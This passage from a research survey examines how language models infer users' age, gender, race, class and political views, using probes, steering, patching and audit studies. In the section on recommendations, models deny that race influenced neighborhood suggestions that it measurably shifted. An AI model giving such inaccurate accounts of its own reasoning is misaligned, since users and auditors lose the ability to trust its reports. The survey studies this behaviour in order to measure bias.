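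| Llama, age | 99 | 92 | 91 | 73 |
| Llama, gender | 94 | 77 | 61 | 65 |
| Llama, race | 91 | 99 | 89 | 90 |
| Llama, class | 99 | 100 | 97 | 21 |
| OLMo, age | 67 | 87 | 25 | 43 |
| OLMo, gender | 44 | 90 | 4 | 44 |
| OLMo, race | 75 | 72 | 1 | 38 |
| OLMo, class | 92 | 100 | 7 | 0 |

Llama did best overall. Most of the low scores for questions come from refusals or from answers that mentioned no group. Gemma never named the user's class, although its probe and its surprisal both got class right nearly every time. The two internal measures can also disagree, as they did for gender in OLMo, where the probe was right in 44% of conversations and the surprisal in 90%. Researchers using only the probe would have concluded that OLMo doesn't retain its users' gender.

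### What stereotyped topics do to the readings

When users stated no identity, the probes should ideally have returned "no information", whatever the topic. The next table shows how often each probe assigned the user to a group, first after neutral topics and then after topics stereotypically associated with that group.

| Group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 100% → 100% | 90% → 95% | 1% → 36% |
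| Teenager | 0% → 42% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 1% |
| Adult | 0% → 11% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 9% |
| Older adult | 0% → 21% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 2% |
| Woman | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Man | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |
| Asian | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
| Black | 28% → 87% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
| White | 8% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| High income | 19% → 66% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
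| Low income | 77% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The first number in each cell is the baseline from conversations on neutral topics. After six rounds about things like bread and movies, Gemma's probes classed every user as a child and 77% as poor. Llama's age probe also classed most users as children. The probes were trained only on greetings, and some of them evidently become unreliable on longer conversations. A reading of "child" in 100% of stereotyped conversations is therefore uninformative on its own, and only the change from neutral to stereotyped topics should be interpreted.

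By this measure, the models' guesses about race and gender changed most. Gemma responded strongly to nearly every stereotype, Llama mainly to those about Hispanic and Asian people, teenagers and women, and OLMo to very few. OLMo's surprisal results again differ from its probe results. With topics associated with women, the share of conversations in which "woman" or an equivalent had the lowest surprisal rose from 16% to 74%, while the probe's reading stayed at zero.

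The models almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked directly, but their answers to indirect questions changed in some cases. After topics associated with Hispanic people, 34% of Llama's answers named that group alone, up from none. The figure for Asian people rose from 2% to 26%. One of Llama's festival stories, written after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, opens with the smell of Korean street food and the sound of K-pop. These details are ghostwritten in a loose sense, though this request almost requires a guess. Gemma's answers about race hardly changed, despite large jumps in its probe readings.

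### How far this answers Garg's objection

A word counter trained on the introductions would learn that "latina" and "hispanic" indicate Hispanic users. It would learn nothing about food or hobbies, because the introductions don't mention any. Given six rounds about miso soup and similar topics, it should produce about the same readings as it does for neutral topics. If so, almost all of Gemma's rise from 7% to 99% for Asian users is above the floor. The design answers the objection in this respect, because the connection between miso soup and "Asian" has to come from the model's own training, as the connection between a Spanish word and its translation did in Garg's example.

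But nobody has computed that floor, and it may be higher than it looks because the models' own replies stay in the conversation. A model told about miso soup could well recommend other "Asian" dishes, and a word counter would then find "asian", the same word that identified Asian users in the introductions. The risk is greatest for race, where one word can describe both people and cuisines. Running the word counter on the full conversations would show how serious this risk is.

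Even with a low floor, the reading might reflect the topic rather than the user. The probe learned its direction from sentences like "I am an asian woman", but the same direction may become active whenever a conversation is about Asian food, regardless of who is eating it. Adding "I think the race of this user is" points the model toward the user, which helps but doesn't rule this out. A control conversation in which the user asks what to cook for a neighbor who loves miso soup could settle the question, because a guess about the user shouldn't change much, while a representation of the topic should. None of the four types of conversation includes such a case.

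The evidence that a model is guessing about the user is strongest where all the measures move together, as they do for Llama and Hispanic stereotypes. In that case, the probe rose from 0% to 54%, the surprisal measure from 0% to 75%, and the indirect answers from 0% to 34%. The evidence is weaker for Gemma and race, where the answers stayed the same, and very weak for OLMo's probes.

Other designs test transfer more strictly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) trains a probe to predict how a demographic group actually answers opinion questions. It scores the probe only on groups left out of training and compares it with a baseline that averages the other groups' answers.

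It is unclear how often this happens with real users, who don't usually mention six stereotyped items in a row. The probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on real conversations in 2026 did much worse. They beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers, and the Gemma probes never beat them for education in PRISM. The probes did best on English proficiency, which shows in a person's wording more directly than religion or marital status does. The low scores are consistent with a few real messages containing little demographic evidence, so they don't rule out a strong guess in the occasional conversation that contains a lot.

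### When topics override a stated identity

The largest part of the 2025 experiment concerns users who state their identity and then discuss topics stereotypically associated with a different group. Each cell below gives two probe readings from the end of the conversation, first for the stated identity and then for the group associated with the topics.

| Stated identity, topics | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
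|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male stereotypes | 69% / 29% | 55% / 39% | 2% / 6% |
| Man, female stereotypes | 56% / 41% | 61% / 29% | 42% / 0% |
| Non-binary, female stereotypes | 37% / 60% | 89% / 1% | 31% / 0% |
| Black, Hispanic stereotypes | 24% / 74% | 99% / 1% | 68% / 9% |
| White, Asian stereotypes | 32% / 68% | 43% / 54% | 83% / 0% |
| Asian, White stereotypes | 99% / 1% | 82% / 0% | 96% / 0% |

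In Gemma, the topics a user mentioned often overrode the identity the user stated. The probe classified Black users who had mentioned Hispanic-associated items as Hispanic three times as often as Black. White-associated topics had little effect for any group, perhaps because models treat many of those items as ordinary. Llama's probe mostly kept to the stated race, except for users who said they were White, but it assigned the wrong gender to 39% of women after male-associated topics. In OLMo, the stated identity tended to be lost without another replacing it. Its probe identified only 9% of women as women even after neutral topics.

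The age and class probes stayed more accurate in Gemma and Llama. Gemma's probe still correctly classified at least 83% of high- and low-income users, and Llama's at least 77%. The probes were weakest at telling teenagers from children. After childish topics, Gemma's probe misclassified 39% of teenagers as children, up from 24%, and Llama's misclassified 23%, up from 2%.

The answers were much less wrong than the probe readings. Only 2% of Gemma's indirect answers to the Black users in the table called them Hispanic, while 46% correctly called them Black. When asked directly, Gemma named a Black user's race 72% of the time after neutral topics but only 18% of the time after Hispanic-associated ones. When it didn't, it left the user's race out and never called them Hispanic.

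Gender is the exception. After male-associated topics, 8% of Gemma's indirect answers to women treated them as men, up from zero. For non-binary users, the share of answers that called them men rose from 3% to 23%. The indirect questions about gender included requests for an email signature with pronouns and for a social media bio, where a mistake would misgender users in text sent or posted under their own names.

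### Steering back to the stated identity

To correct these errors, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models with the probes. They multiplied the probe weights for the user's stated group by a factor N and added the result to the activations in ten of the later layers while the model answered the test questions. They chose N based on output quality, settling on 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights are about a hundred times smaller. If N is too large, the output stops making sense, as when a story about a man's hobby ended by repeating "tells him he will be a" over and over.

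Steering at moderate strength worked well. Afterward, the stated group usually had the lowest surprisal. The reported minimum was 77% of conversations, but the detailed results include lower figures, such as about 54% for non-binary users in Llama. Steering also made the models' answers more accurate. For men who had discussed female-associated topics, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that correctly treated them as men rose from 46% to 81%, and the share that treated them as women fell from 9% to zero. For White users with Hispanic-associated topics, OLMo's share of correct answers rose from 12% to 91%.

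Llama did slightly worse for Hispanic users, whose group its answers had already named most of the time, and results for class barely changed in any model's indirect answers. More mentions also aren't always an improvement, even though naming the right group always raises the score. A user who said "I'm a Black woman" at the start may not want every later answer to bring it up.

This remedy also needs a stated identity to steer toward, which few users provide. For the other users, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered toward "no information", which mostly failed. After female-associated topics, Gemma's gender guesses fell slightly, from 40% to 35% of indirect answers. But answers that named the stereotyped group rose from 34% to 42% in Llama for Hispanic stereotypes, and from 33% to 44% in OLMo for Black stereotypes.

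The training data may explain the failure. The probes learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hi, how are you?", so the direction may only represent a message without an "I am a…" statement. If so, adding it wouldn't remove an association that the model has already drawn from six rounds of conversation.

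## Testing whether the guess controls the output

After six rounds of topics associated with Asian people, Gemma's race probe classified nearly every user as Asian, yet Gemma's answers hardly changed. A probe can detect a guess that has little effect on the output because each layer adds its results to the activations it receives and passes on the sum. Information from an early layer can therefore stay readable in later layers even if none of them uses it.

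Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for this gap in a model's guess about expertise. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both people in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor, and none stated any credentials. A probe at layer 8 of 80 correctly identified which of four expertise levels the conversation partner had 79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

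The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one person's expertise. They computed the difference between the two sets of activations, added it to one conversation (the target) at a single layer to make it resemble the other (the source), and let the model run on. This technique is known as activation patching. They scored its effect as

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

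where p is the confidence of a probe near the end of the network that the partner has the source conversation's level of expertise. An E of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an E of 1 means it had the full effect. At layer 8, where the probe read expertise best, E was 0.01. It reached 0.86 at layer 36 and exceeded 0.90 from layer 40. Late patches also changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 left them almost untouched.

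The low score at layer 8 shows that the best layer for reading a guess can be a poor place to change it. The score doesn't prove that expertise has no effect on the model's output, because the difference comes from a single position, just before the model's next turn, and later layers can still pick up the original partner's style from earlier tokens.

Probes can also miss activations that affect the output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching some activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

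In *What Kind of User Are You*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Chen (2025) distinguish the effect of the user's attributes on the model's activations from the effect of those activations on its answer. A probe measures only the first effect, while steering and patching test the second.

### Revealed belief, consistency and control

Asking a model what it has guessed about a user isn't reliable, because it may decline to answer. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the assumptions in the model's answers to other requests. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model describes a renewal center in Tokyo, it has treated the user as Japanese.

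The researchers, who work at the AI research group Transluce, write M for the model, x for the conversation so far and h(x) for the activations. They add follow-up requests z₁ … z_k to the conversation, one at a time, and collect the answers:

yᵢ = M([x; zᵢ])

Another language model judges which value of an attribute, such as "female", each answer assumes. The revealed belief, A_revealed(x), is the average or majority vote of these judgments. The calculation doesn't use the user's true attribute, so if the answers treat a woman as a man, the revealed belief is "male".

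Now suppose a decoder, Â, predicts the attribute from the activations. Its consistency is how often its prediction matches the revealed belief:

Â(h(x)) = A_revealed(x)

To test control, the researchers change the activations from h to h′ so that the decoder's prediction becomes a new value, a′. They then check how often the model's own answers follow:

A_revealed([x; h → h′]) = a′

Choi and colleagues also measure how often the decoder and the model agree while the activations are changing, which they call decoder-control alignment. They accept that a decoder could pass all these tests without finding the model's one "true" representation of the user, and they doubt that such a representation is well defined. This matters little for a study of drafts, where the important question is whether the draft changes.

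The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is a weaker part of the test. It reads the conversation and the answer, then picks the attribute value the assistant seems to have assumed, or "none of the above". This works well when the assistant answers "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" by suggesting a dress. But the judge also sees the user's words, so its choice could reflect its own guess about the user rather than the assistant's.

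### Three sets of conversations

Choi and colleagues used two synthetic datasets and one real one. The table shows what they kept for the smaller of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Source of the cue | Request that reveals the guess | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | An instruction placed before the conversation | An ordinary question, such as how many calories to eat | 78,964 of 399,232 |
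| SelfDescribe | A stereotyped self-description | A Wikipedia infobox | 2,666 of 4,000 |
| PRISM | A conversation with a real person | A Wikipedia infobox and an obituary | Those where both drafts imply the same gender |

SynthSys covers 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 values. One of its instructions tells the model that it is "conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month". To keep an example, the researchers required the revealed belief to match the intended value. They also required the probability of that value to be at least slightly higher than when the model got the same question without the instruction:

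p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01

This second condition removes cases where the model would have given the answer anyway. Llama tends to assume that users are American, for example, so an answer suited to an American isn't evidence that the model used the instruction. One percentage point is a low threshold, though, because the researchers estimated each probability from only two sampled answers.

For the SelfDescribe dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini wrote stereotypical first-person descriptions that suggest a user's gender, country, occupation or religion. One fictional user can't start the day without "a steaming bowl of kimchi jjigae". Another, whom the dataset labels female, often feels anxious while shopping for clothes. The researchers kept a description only if Llama's infobox gave the intended answer, so the remaining examples are those where Llama shares the other models' stereotypes.

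Filtering makes sense for training a decoder, which needs examples where the model makes a clear guess. But the filtered results can't show how often models guess. For SynthSys, four out of five examples failed the filter, some because they were badly written and others because the model didn't use the cue as intended.

### Infoboxes, obituaries and a story about a woman

The researchers added two ghostwriting requests to PRISM conversations. One was "Write a hypothetical but realistic Wikipedia biography infobox for me." An infobox is the panel at the top of a Wikipedia article that lists facts such as a person's birthplace and occupation. The other was "Write a hypothetical but realistic obituary about me. Don't ask any further questions."

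Someone who has only asked how to pay off a credit card debt has given the model almost no personal details to use in either text. The word "hypothetical" lets the model invent them, and the obituary request rules out asking the user, which would otherwise be sensible. An obituary in English is also hard to write without "he" or "she", so these requests show which gender the model picks when it has to pick one. A request for a third-person bio for a team's web page also pushes the model to pick a gender, but a request for a cover letter usually doesn't, because "I" has no gender.

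The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 models to "Write a story about me in 3rd person", again without further questions. This third request didn't work because the main character was almost always female, whatever the earlier conversation had been about. This is a task default, a detail that a model tends to write for a certain kind of request whoever the user is.

In a single draft, a task default can look just like a guess about the user. To tell them apart, researchers have to keep the request fixed and vary the conversation. In a made-up example, a model writes a story about a woman 95% of the time, whether the earlier conversation was with a nurse or a bricklayer. It puts "female" in the infobox 80% of the time for the nurse and 30% for the bricklayer, so only the infobox depends on the user. If researchers tested only female users, the stories would make the model appear to guess gender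 correctly almost every time.

The distinction also affects who gets a wrong draft and what could prevent it. A guess based on occupation is wrong for people who are unusual for their occupation, and removing the occupation from the prompt might help them. The story default is wrong for nearly every man, however typical he is, and removing cues wouldn't help because the model isn't using any. It has a similar cause to the default voice, but it affects a fact about the person as well as the style.

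A model may also have a default user, a profile it assumes when the conversation contains no hints about the user. Unlike a task default, this profile should carry over from one request to another. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the representations of users across thousands of conversations in three models and decoded the result. The average user was male, European and middle-income, though the models' confidence in these attributes was fairly low and the choice of conversations probably influenced the result. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, wrote about a woman when asked for a story, but that choice is unlikely to come from a general assumption that users are women.

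For PRISM, Choi and colleagues kept a conversation if the infobox and the obituary implied the same gender, even if that gender was wrong. The two could agree just because both requests default to the same gender, so the researchers chose two requests that didn't lean heavily toward one answer. They found such requests only for gender in Llama 3.1 8B. Every request they tried was heavily biased for age, region, employment and marital status, and for all attributes in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. So in short drafts based on real conversations, the kind of text requested may often matter more than any guess the model has made about the user.

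### Reading the guess with a trained decoder

Choi and colleagues' decoder is a copy of the language model with a small set of additional trained weights. It receives the original model's activations on the user's message, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and answers in words. They call this approach LatentQA, after earlier work by Pan and colleagues. Unlike linear probing, it doesn't need a separate classifier for each attribute.

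Two other models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the training questions and answers from the filtered SynthSys examples. The decoder never received activations from the instruction that revealed the attribute. In the exercise example, it received only the activations from the question about calories, so it had to rely on whatever information about the user they contained. The researchers also left six attributes, including gender and age, out of the main training set.

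On the filtered PRISM conversations, the decoder's answer matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly. The decoder's answer matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the true genders of other PRISM users. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the probe received activations from only five tokens while the decoder received the user's whole last message. But it supports the idea that a tool trained to predict who users are may be worse at predicting how the model will treat them, which was the reason for introducing revealed beliefs.

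The 73% would be less impressive if most of the revealed beliefs were the same gender.

For the 70B model, the decoder matched users' true gender 47% of the time. When asked directly, the model answered correctly 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, which also used PRISM, always giving the most common gender scored about 50, so 47% is not evidence that the 70B model knew its users' gender. Choi and colleagues could not compare the decoder's guesses with a revealed belief, because they had found no suitable request for this model.

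A decoder's answer in words doesn't show where the answer came from. In a follow-up paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first reduced each token's activations to 16 active "concepts" out of about 33,000. With enough training, the new decoder read gender and age about as well as the original, and researchers could inspect the concepts behind an answer. For one user whom the instruction described as having "male-pattern genetic predispositions", these concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

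### Steering through the decoder

To test whether the guess controls the output, Choi and colleagues used the decoder to work out how to change the model's activations. For example, to change the guess about a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, they had GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fit a Lebanese user. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the changed activations back into the original model and had it complete the infobox. For gender, they started the infobox themselves and measured the probability of each answer in the gender field. For country, occupation and religion, they had the model write five completions and the judge read them.

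The researchers tried two versions of the decoder. One read only layer 15, in the middle of the 8B model, and the other read every layer. Both read attributes about equally well. Steering changed the output of both decoders to the new attribute, but it changed the original model's answers only when the researchers used the all-layer version. With the layer-15 version, the decoder's output changed to a Lebanese user while the model mostly kept writing about a Swiss user.

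The 20 steps favor any change that produces the desired decoder output, even if it barely affects the original model. Editing one layer may also be too late, because later tokens have already copied information about the user from earlier layers. An all-layer edit changes those earlier layers too, but its agreement with the model during steering was good for gender and worse for the other attributes.

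Changing the decoder's training data showed even more clearly that reading accuracy is a poor guide to whether a tool can change what the model writes. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data read attributes almost perfectly on SelfDescribe but steered the model worse on that dataset. A decoder trained on unfiltered SynthSys examples read attributes less well but steered just as effectively.

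All of these steering tests used SelfDescribe, in which two language models wrote the users to sound as typical of their group as possible. Choi and colleagues didn't steer the model on PRISM, so all their evidence that the guess controls a draft comes from invented users.

### Editing individual neurons

Steering through the decoder is awkward because the researchers choose the edit by its effect on the tool they are testing, so they ran another test with edits that didn't involve the decoder. A method called circuit tracing estimates which neurons, the individual units within a layer, contributed to a particular output. From its results, the researchers hand-picked 14 neurons that influenced the answer "France", 26 for "India" and 8 for "South Korea".

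They then set the neurons for one country to unusually strong values while the model processed the user's message. They used nine strengths, from 0.1 to 0.9 times an extreme value that each neuron almost never reaches in ordinary text. The infobox became more likely to name the chosen country as the strength increased. The decoder's answer followed this change fairly closely, although the decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind.

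Here the layer-15 decoder did as well as the all-layer one. It could detect a real change in the model when that change came from another source, which suggests that it failed earlier because it couldn't find an effective edit.

The researchers selected the neurons only for their effect on the country named in the infobox, so the neurons may represent France as a topic rather than as the user's country. The same doubt applies to probe readings after talk of miso soup.

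### Writing a new guess and removing an old one

Holmov and colleagues trained a single tool to both read and change the guess. They gave one copy of a model a real conversation and recorded its answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. A second copy got the questions without the conversation. The tool compressed the first copy's activations, h, into 128 numbers, v = Ah, and added Bv to the second copy's activations. Training adjusted A and B until the second copy gave the same answers as the first, so the 128 numbers had to encode the guess.

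The researchers then used these numbers to steer each model toward a different answer, such as "female" instead of "male". The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Steering with the 128 numbers | Steering with ordinary activations | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Some of this advantage is built in, because the tool learned to change answers to the same kind of question that the test used. In Llama, the edits also changed 37% of answers about attributes that the researchers weren't trying to change. For longer text, the paper gives only examples. In one, changing the model's guess about the user's gender flipped the gender of a story's protagonist. If this holds more generally, a strong enough change to the guess can override what the model would write by default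 for a task.

Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on stated attributes, similar to the probes Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on introductions. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on real conversations, where chance was about 0.34. On the real conversations, the probes were scored against the model's own multiple-choice answers, so the model's wrong guesses about users don't explain the low score.

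Another kind of causal test removes information and checks whether the model's behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this approach to a 2021 method called amnesic probing. Experiments with that method found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily show how much a task depends on the information the probe reads.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied film recommendations. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations with and without cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the phrase "no cap", each ending in a request for five films. They then measured how much the cues changed five models' internal activations and recommendations. For some cues, the two changes were strongly correlated (up to 0.87). Cues associated with White people didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and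 the correlations for those cues were weak.

In three of the models, the researchers then removed the direction in which a cue had shifted the activations. This could suppress the cue's effect on the films, often better than telling the model to ignore demographics. They could remove one attribute's effect while keeping another's only for some models and attributes. A mention of Kwanzaa may still have affected the films only as a topic, without the model guessing the user's race.

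Okamoto and Sarti patched a model with 70 billion parameters, but the experiments that steered or removed a guess all used models with 7 or 8 billion, far smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026. Some less direct evidence comes from a more capable model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the model's activations in words. An early version of Opus 4.6 had sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian.

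One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The descriptions often contain false details, so the training data is stronger evidence. The researchers didn't report changing the guess about the user's language to see whether the answer would switch to English.

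## When models act on the guess and when they ignore it

Steering changes a model's guess about the user from outside, but in ordinary use the guess comes from the conversation and may or may not affect the answer. Researchers usually test whether it does by sending the same request from different users and comparing the answers.

### Changing only the name

OpenAI ran the largest test of this kind, reported in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). First-person fairness means fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had looked at people whom a system ranks or screens, such as loan applicants, but people probably ask a chatbot to write their own résumé more often than to screen someone else's.

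The researchers collected the opening messages of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to them under different first names. This setup was realistic because ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, often from a saved memory. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers to the same message, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without telling it which was which. They asked it whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an earlier version that revealed the genders, GPT-4o labeled nearly every difference harmful, often even after the researchers swapped the gender labels.

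Chance alone can produce a pair that looks stereotyped. One message asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks one meaning at random, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. The study therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

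net rate = P(stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype)

Here that gives 25% − 25% = 0. ChatGPT's real answers did vary with the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

Across random messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story. The other models stayed below 1% on each of 66 common tasks. Answer quality, including accuracy and clarity, didn't differ significantly between groups.

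The results for race are less certain than those for gender, because GPT-4o's ratings matched people's less well. The correlation was 0.86 for gender but 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. Race generally had less effect than gender, except in travel, where ChatGPT had a slight tendency to recommend restaurants that matched the ethnicity of the user's name. When asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended an Asian fusion restaurant to Quynh and an American one to Carole.

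ChatGPT also had stereotype rates about twice as high when the name came from a saved memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. ChatGPT receives that profile with a note that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Eloundou and colleagues didn't test whether the note explains the gap, but it may well contribute.

### Why stories fared worst

A story request leaves almost everything open, including who the hero is and what they do for a living. Eloundou and colleagues attribute the higher rates of stereotyping to this freedom. Longer answers also have more places for a stereotype to appear, and OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that open-ended tasks with longer answers were more likely to produce one.

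According to the news site DevX, Eloundou said training on human feedback may also play a part because it pushes ChatGPT to please the user.

The paper's own comparison suggests the opposite, though. In the four models the researchers tested before and after reinforcement learning, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward. Before this training, GPT-4o-mini, when asked "What is 44:4", told Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony about chromosomes. After it, the model told both of them that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Both accounts could be right, if training removes most stereotypes but leaves some where the model has little other information to use.

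### Recommendations and denials

Requests for recommendations also leave the model many possible answers. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven models, asking which American universities to consider or which neighborhoods to live in. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others only hinted at it, through dialect or a detail associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers then looked up the share of people of the user's race in each recommended place and averaged the shares.

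Stating a race had the largest effect on the recommendations, except for White users, whose recommendations were close to those for users who gave no cue. Details associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. Dialect was, however, associated with different descriptions of the neighborhoods, even though all users had stated the same transportation needs. The models emphasized subways and buses to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and access by car to Asian users.

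Next, the researchers asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighborhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's reply. The last column covers requests without any cue.

| Model | Said race mattered | Said it didn't | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
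| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

If the denials were accurate, the second and third columns would be about the same. When users had only hinted at their race, the models reported considering it in at most 7.7% of cases. When GPT-4o Mini denied considering race, the universities it had recommended to Black users averaged 11.18% Black students, almost the same as the 11.17% without a cue. Kantharuban and colleagues' claim that every model's recommendations to non-White users were biased even when it denied considering race is therefore slightly too strong.

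A denial could also be literally true, if the model matched the neighborhood to the volunteering the user mentioned and never inferred a race. It would still mislead the user, because mentioning the volunteering did shift the recommendations toward one group's neighborhoods.

### Salary advice and book suggestions

All of these models are now old. A 2026 follow-up to *What gives you away*, an online study of the cues that small models react to, compared small open models with three much newer ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, steering toward a higher social class raised salary recommendations by 141%, enough to turn $60,000 into about $145,000. The small models also recommended higher salaries to men and were less encouraging to a woman who asked whether she should apply for a job.

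The newer models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, still produced stereotypes readily in fiction. Their surgeons and engineers were mostly men, their nurses and teachers were mostly women, and their housekeepers were often called Maria. In a story, José earned around $42,000 and Wei around $111,000. The same researcher then put characters like these in the role of the user.

| Request | Difference between users | Result |
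|---|---|---|
| Help with a budget | The names José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha | The same assumed income, $4,000 a month |
| Advice, signed with a name | Emily or Michael | The same advice |
| Chest symptoms | Six names | All 40 answers took the symptoms seriously |
| Salary advice | Talk of Aspen and boarding school, or of double shifts and a cold apartment | From Gemini, about $147,500 or $145,000 |
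| A book suggestion | "hii 😊 looking for a book rec!!" or a blunt version | More romance, or more science fiction and thrillers |
| Travel suggestions | Feminine or masculine style | More on safety and wellness, or on adventure, surfing and nightlife |

In the salary test, Gemini's advice to the two users differed by only 2%, but when asked afterward what they already earned, it guessed $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to name a figure but pointed to Aspen and boarding school as cues. The models didn't ignore gender altogether, since users who wrote "I am a woman" got advice tailored to women.

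These tests were small and informal. Even if the true dismissal rate were about 7%, forty answers could plausibly include no dismissals, and these forty were spread over six names. The income question also came after the salary advice, so Gemini may have guessed the incomes only when asked, rather than guessing them earlier and ignoring them when it gave the advice.

The newer models also can't be compared directly with the small ones, because the 141% came from changing activations, which outsiders can't do with GPT-5.6 or Gemini. A fair comparison would require giving the small models the same conversations about Aspen and double shifts.

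### Is it the emoji or the gender?

The two book requests suggest different genders, but the first is also more cheerful, and a cheerful request might call for a lighter book whoever wrote it. The models described the writer as probably a woman, sometimes citing the emoji, but only when asked after they had suggested a book.

*What gives you away* includes one attempt to distinguish the guesses a model acts on from those it ignores. Its main experiment measured how each of 520 single edits to ordinary messages changed the readings of probes on Llama-3.2-3B. Emoji edits changed the gender reading most. Adding an emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

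In another test, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The probe gave an 88% probability that the user was male. With an emoji added, it gave a 90% probability that the user was female, and the model's answer included more about anxiety and reassurance. The researcher then kept the emoji but steered the model back toward "male", and the extra material about anxiety disappeared.

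This suggests that the emoji had its effect through the gender direction, but it is a single example from a very small model. The probe also scored "My husband and I" as more likely to come from a man than "My wife and I", apparently because any male word pushes the score toward "male". Steering along that direction may therefore change more than the model's guess about the user.

### Politics from four opinions

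A model can also infer a user's political views and act on them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, four opinions from each of two invented users. One user favored gun rights, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity programs and worried about vaccination. The other held the opposite views. Neither named a party. A third user gave no opinions. The researchers entered the opinions as custom instructions or discussed them with ChatGPT until it saved them to memory, then asked eight questions in new chats.

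When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT told the conservative user (with custom instructions) to support church programs and secure the borders. It told the liberal user to invest in universal education and act on climate change. The conservative user had never mentioned church or immigration. ChatGPT had inferred the rest of a typical Republican's views from four opinions, which is stereotyping even though those opinions were real. Its answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change varied much less.

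The study also measured how many words two answers share, using the Jaccard similarity:

J = (distinct words in both answers) / (distinct words in either answer)

The liberal user's answers with custom instructions were closest to those for the user without opinions, at 0.32 on average. The conservative user's answers from custom instructions and from memory scored only 0.23 against each other.

These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers asked most questions only once per setup and don't report how similar two answers to the same user would be by chance. When they repeated a question about the month's news on another day, the same user got mostly different stories. The church programs and border security are better evidence than the scores.

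### Discrimination, taste or room to guess

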